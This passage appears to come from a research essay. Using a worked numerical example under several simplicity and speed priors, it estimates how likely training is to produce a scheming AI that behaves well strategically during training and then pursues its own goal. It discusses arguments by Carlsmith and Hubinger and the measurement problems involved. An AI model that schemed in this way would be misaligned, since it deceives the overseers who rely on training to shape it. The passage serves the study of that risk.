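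If every 200-bit string has equal weight, we count the strings that begin with each program. A's program leaves 105 spare bits, so 2^105 strings begin with it, and 2^110 begin with B's. Each program in C begins 2^102 strings, which makes 2^121 for the family. The ratios are again 1 to 32 to 65,536, because making a program one bit shorter doubles the number of strings that begin with it, just as it doubles the program's length weight.

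C is the most likely of the three, even though every program in it is longer than A and B. Half of all possible goals would work for C, so specifying its goal takes only one bit, whereas B needs one particular goal, which takes all 20 bits. C therefore needs 19 fewer bits for its goal but eight more for the extra reasoning. This net difference of 11 bits makes C 2^11 = 2,048 times as likely as B. The whole family has the same total probability as a single 79-bit program.

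In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of any particular goal in it. In this example, comparing only the shortest program in each family would put B first, A second and C last. Hubinger compares the simplest system of each type, which Carlsmith takes to be a way of approximating the type's total probability. That approximation fails badly here because C's weight comes from the number of its programs.

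### The jump at 98 bits

At 92 bits, B's program leaves two spare bits and begins four strings. A and C don't fit, so B gets everything. C remains at zero until the strings are long enough to hold its programs:

| Length of strings | Strings for A | Strings for B | Strings for C | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 bits | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 97 bits | 4 | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| 98 bits | 8 | 256 | 524,288 | 99.95% |
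| 99 bits | 16 | 512 | 1,048,576 | 99.95% |

Going from 97 to 98 bits doubles the number of strings for A and B and admits all 524,288 programs of C, so B's share falls from 97% to 0.05%. Each further bit doubles all three counts, so the shares stay the same.

The jump is sharp because all the goals in C have descriptions of the same length. If some took 15 bits and others 25, C would start to appear at 93 bits and its share would rise in stages. But any limit between 90 and 92 bits would still exclude it. Assuming that "all programs up to some length are equally likely" therefore doesn't determine the result unless the length is given or is clearly well above that of every program that matters.

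### Dividing by running time

The fourth prior, based on Levin's complexity measure, divides each program's length weight by its number of steps. A's weight becomes 2^-95 ÷ 2^5 = 2^-100, B's 2^-90 ÷ 2^20 = 2^-110, and C's 2^-79 ÷ 2^25 = 2^-104. In units of 2^-110 these are 1,024, 1 and 64, so A gets 1,024 ÷ 1,089, or 94%, of the total weight.

The penalty helps the rule-follower much more than it helps the planner with the intended goal. C was 2,048 times as likely as B without the penalty and is still 64 times as likely with it. If A's program were four bits longer, A and C would be equally likely. A broader test could easily add those four bits, since A needs new rules for each kind of task.

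*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a suitable penalty on running time would favour an honest planner, which stores the intended goal, over a deceptive one, which has to work out that goal on every run. Which planner the prior favours depends on how it weighs running time against program length in bits. The post suggests that, under most reasonable weightings, storing a useful fact incurs a smaller total penalty than working it out again, because a search has to consider many wrong candidates, but it describes this as a vague intuition.

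In the example, C runs for 2^5 times as long as B, which is five doublings. Cancelling C's 11-bit lead over B would take a penalty of 2.2 bits per doubling, but under Levin's cost the penalty is one bit. A overtakes C at a penalty of only 0.8 bits per doubling, so no penalty makes B the most likely family.

The post also suggests a training procedure in which developers start with very little computation per action and raise the limit until the system performs well. In this example they would stop at 32 steps, because A already passes. If the test were too broad for any list of rules, they would stop at about a million steps with B, before C had enough time to run. The procedure therefore favours B over C only if no program without a general planner can pass.

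C's running time is also a guess, and a smaller one would put C ahead of A under the fourth prior. Carlsmith considers a network that can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence and supposes that deciding to scheme takes ten of them, or 0.1%. If C took only 0.1% longer than B, its weight would be about 2^-99, giving C a share of about 67% and A about 33%.

### A shorter code for the intended goal

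The fifth prior is the universal prior for another language that has a 5-bit code for the intended goal. B's program shrinks from 90 bits to 75, and its weight rises from 2^-90 to 2^-75. C's weight is still 2^-79, so B is now 16 times as likely as C and has a share of about 94%.

A short code for one goal leaves less room for the others. In the first language, the million 20-bit codes fill all the space available for goals. A 5-bit code takes up 1/32 of that space, so it displaces 32,768 of the 20-bit codes. If half of those belonged to C and the language no longer included their goals, C would lose about 3% of its weight, and B's share would still be 94%.

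B and C are equally likely when the intended goal takes nine bits. A could be the most likely in a different language. If a built-in routine cut A's program from 95 to 75 bits and the other programs stayed the same length, A would have about 94% of the probability.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual convention in algorithmic information theory, that numerical statements of probability hold only up to a constant factor. Between the two languages, the odds of B to C change from 1:2,048 to 16:1, a factor of 2^15, or 32,768. That is small for such a constant, so by this convention the two languages do not disagree. A theorist who wants only results that hold for every universal machine therefore gets no prediction about which family is more probable.

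### One share per family

The last prior ignores the number of programs in each family, their length and their running time. Carlsmith's restaurant analogy suggests a reason for doing something like this. If training favours or disfavours schemers as a class, as a diner might prefer one cuisine, the number of possible schemers matters less.

The result depends on how we divide the programs into families. If we merge A and B because neither wants power, C gets half the weight. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of system that could get high reward: those that want the specified goal, those that want something closely correlated with it, those that want reward, and schemers. Weighting these equally would give schemers 25%. If instead every goal in C counts as its own family, there are 524,290 families, and the goals in C together get more than 99.999%.

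Equal weight per family is therefore no more neutral than equal weight per program. Someone could defend a particular division by arguing that training treats all programs within a family alike, but that claim needs evidence.

### When C stops dominating

Two of the invented numbers decide the contest between B and C under the universal prior. The shared planner cancels out, and so does the length of a goal if all goals cost the same. What remains is

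weight of C ÷ weight of B = number of workable goals ÷ 2^(extra bits)

where a workable goal is one that leads the planner to pass for strategic reasons. With 2^19 goals and eight extra bits, this is the same 2^11 as before. The table gives C's share for other values.

| Workable goals | 2 extra bits | 8 extra bits | 13 extra bits | 19 extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 (2^19) | over 99.99% | 99.95% | 98.4% | 49.2% |
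| 8,192 (2^13) | 99.95% | 96.9% | 49.2% | 1.5% |
| 256 (2^8) | 98.4% | 49.2% | 2.9% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |

With eight extra bits, C has exactly half the total weight when 264 of the million possible goals (about one in 4,000) are workable, and less than half when fewer are. So C would still dominate if only 0.1% of goals led to scheming, rather than half of them, as assumed.

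If we keep the 2^19 workable goals and vary the number of extra bits, C has 66% of the weight with 18 extra bits and 49% with 19. C therefore has about half the weight when the extra reasoning takes about as many bits as C saves by not specifying the intended goal. When C's share falls, nearly all of the difference goes to B, because B is 32 times as likely as A.

There are arguments for quite different numbers of extra bits. Hubinger claims in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that scheming adds only computation, which would make the number zero and raise C's advantage over B to 2^19. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning might need parameters of its own. The post on speed and simplicity considers a schemer that stores the intended goal, checks whether it is still in training, and switches to its own goal afterward. Such a program would need another 20 bits in the example, for a total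 of 28 extra bits. C's share would fall to 0.2% and B's would rise to 97%. Whether C dominates therefore depends on how its code implements scheming.

If one bad goal in C had a code shorter than 12 bits, the program with that goal would also outweigh B on its own, because 70 + 8 + 12 is 90. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in for the simplest possible long-term goal. He points out that, given a strong preference for simplicity, we would expect a system to want hydrogen even if its training had been all about gold coins. He is sceptical of such predictions, and goals that were prominent in training may also be the easiest for a network to adopt.

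How much an 11-bit advantage matters depends on what else training favours. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent at least halves the number of goals still in contention. A hundred steps would then overcome the ratio, and large training runs have far more. By the same reasoning, 11 steps would overcome C's lead over B, but only if those steps favour B. More tests that both families pass would not change the ratio, so training would have to penalise something like C's longer running time.

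Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves at most 50 bits, which allows for 2^50 concepts. He considers this saving very small next to a trillion parameters. If the goals in the example are 50 bits long and half of them are workable, C is 2^41 (about two trillion) times as likely as B.

### Inputs nobody can measure

For a real system, the first inputs we lack are the program lengths. A programmer can count the bits in a program, but *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it is less clear how to do this for the function a neural network computes. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), the older theory of description length doesn't apply to neural networks either, because it assumes that different weights always give different models, which is false for them. The paper uses singular learning theory to extend the older theory.

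*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a network's regret can put an upper limit on the description length of its trained parameters. Regret is roughly the extra error the network makes because it is still learning, measured by having it predict each new piece of data before training on it. The description length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training method tends to produce, which is closer than a programming language to the kind of prior that matters for real systems. But the limit applies to the whole network, so it doesn't separate the bits that describe a goal from the rest. Upper limits for two networks also don't show which one has the longer description.

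Measurements of volume in weight space have a similar problem. For the small language model Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose had to choose how much the predictions could change before a network counted as different. Their estimates imply that halving this cutoff would add about 15 million bits, whereas the C family's lead over B is 11 bits. Some of that difference would cancel in a comparison of two similar networks, but even the order of two networks can change during training. Their poisoned image classifier had a larger volume than the network it was compared with for much of training, and a smaller one only after about 30,000 steps.

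The number of workable goals is even harder to estimate. Carlsmith says in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure rather than a count. A real computer has finitely many parameter settings, but nobody knows how to tell which settings encode which goal. Experiments could show how often training with different goals leads to strategic good behaviour, but the experimenters would have to choose the goals, which would introduce another prior.

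Engineers can measure a network's total running time by counting its operations, but they can't yet tell how many of those operations serve a hidden motive. The post on speed and simplicity suggests that experiments on models close to current ones could measure how long a system takes to work out a given fact, which would help estimate C's running time. Estimating the exchange rate would also require knowing how strongly training responds to a bit of length compared with a doubling of running time.

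The division into 70, eight and 20 bits may not correspond to anything in a trained network. A commenter on that post objected to its assumption of a planner that works for any goal, because nobody knows how to get gradient descent to produce general abilities separate from goals. The author replied that goals built into a large pile of heuristics would strengthen the case against deception, since they would take up much more space. In the example, a planner built around the intended goal would make B shorter than 90 bits, and C might need its own planner. The 70 bits would then no longer cancel out, and counting workable goals would not be enough to decide between B and C.
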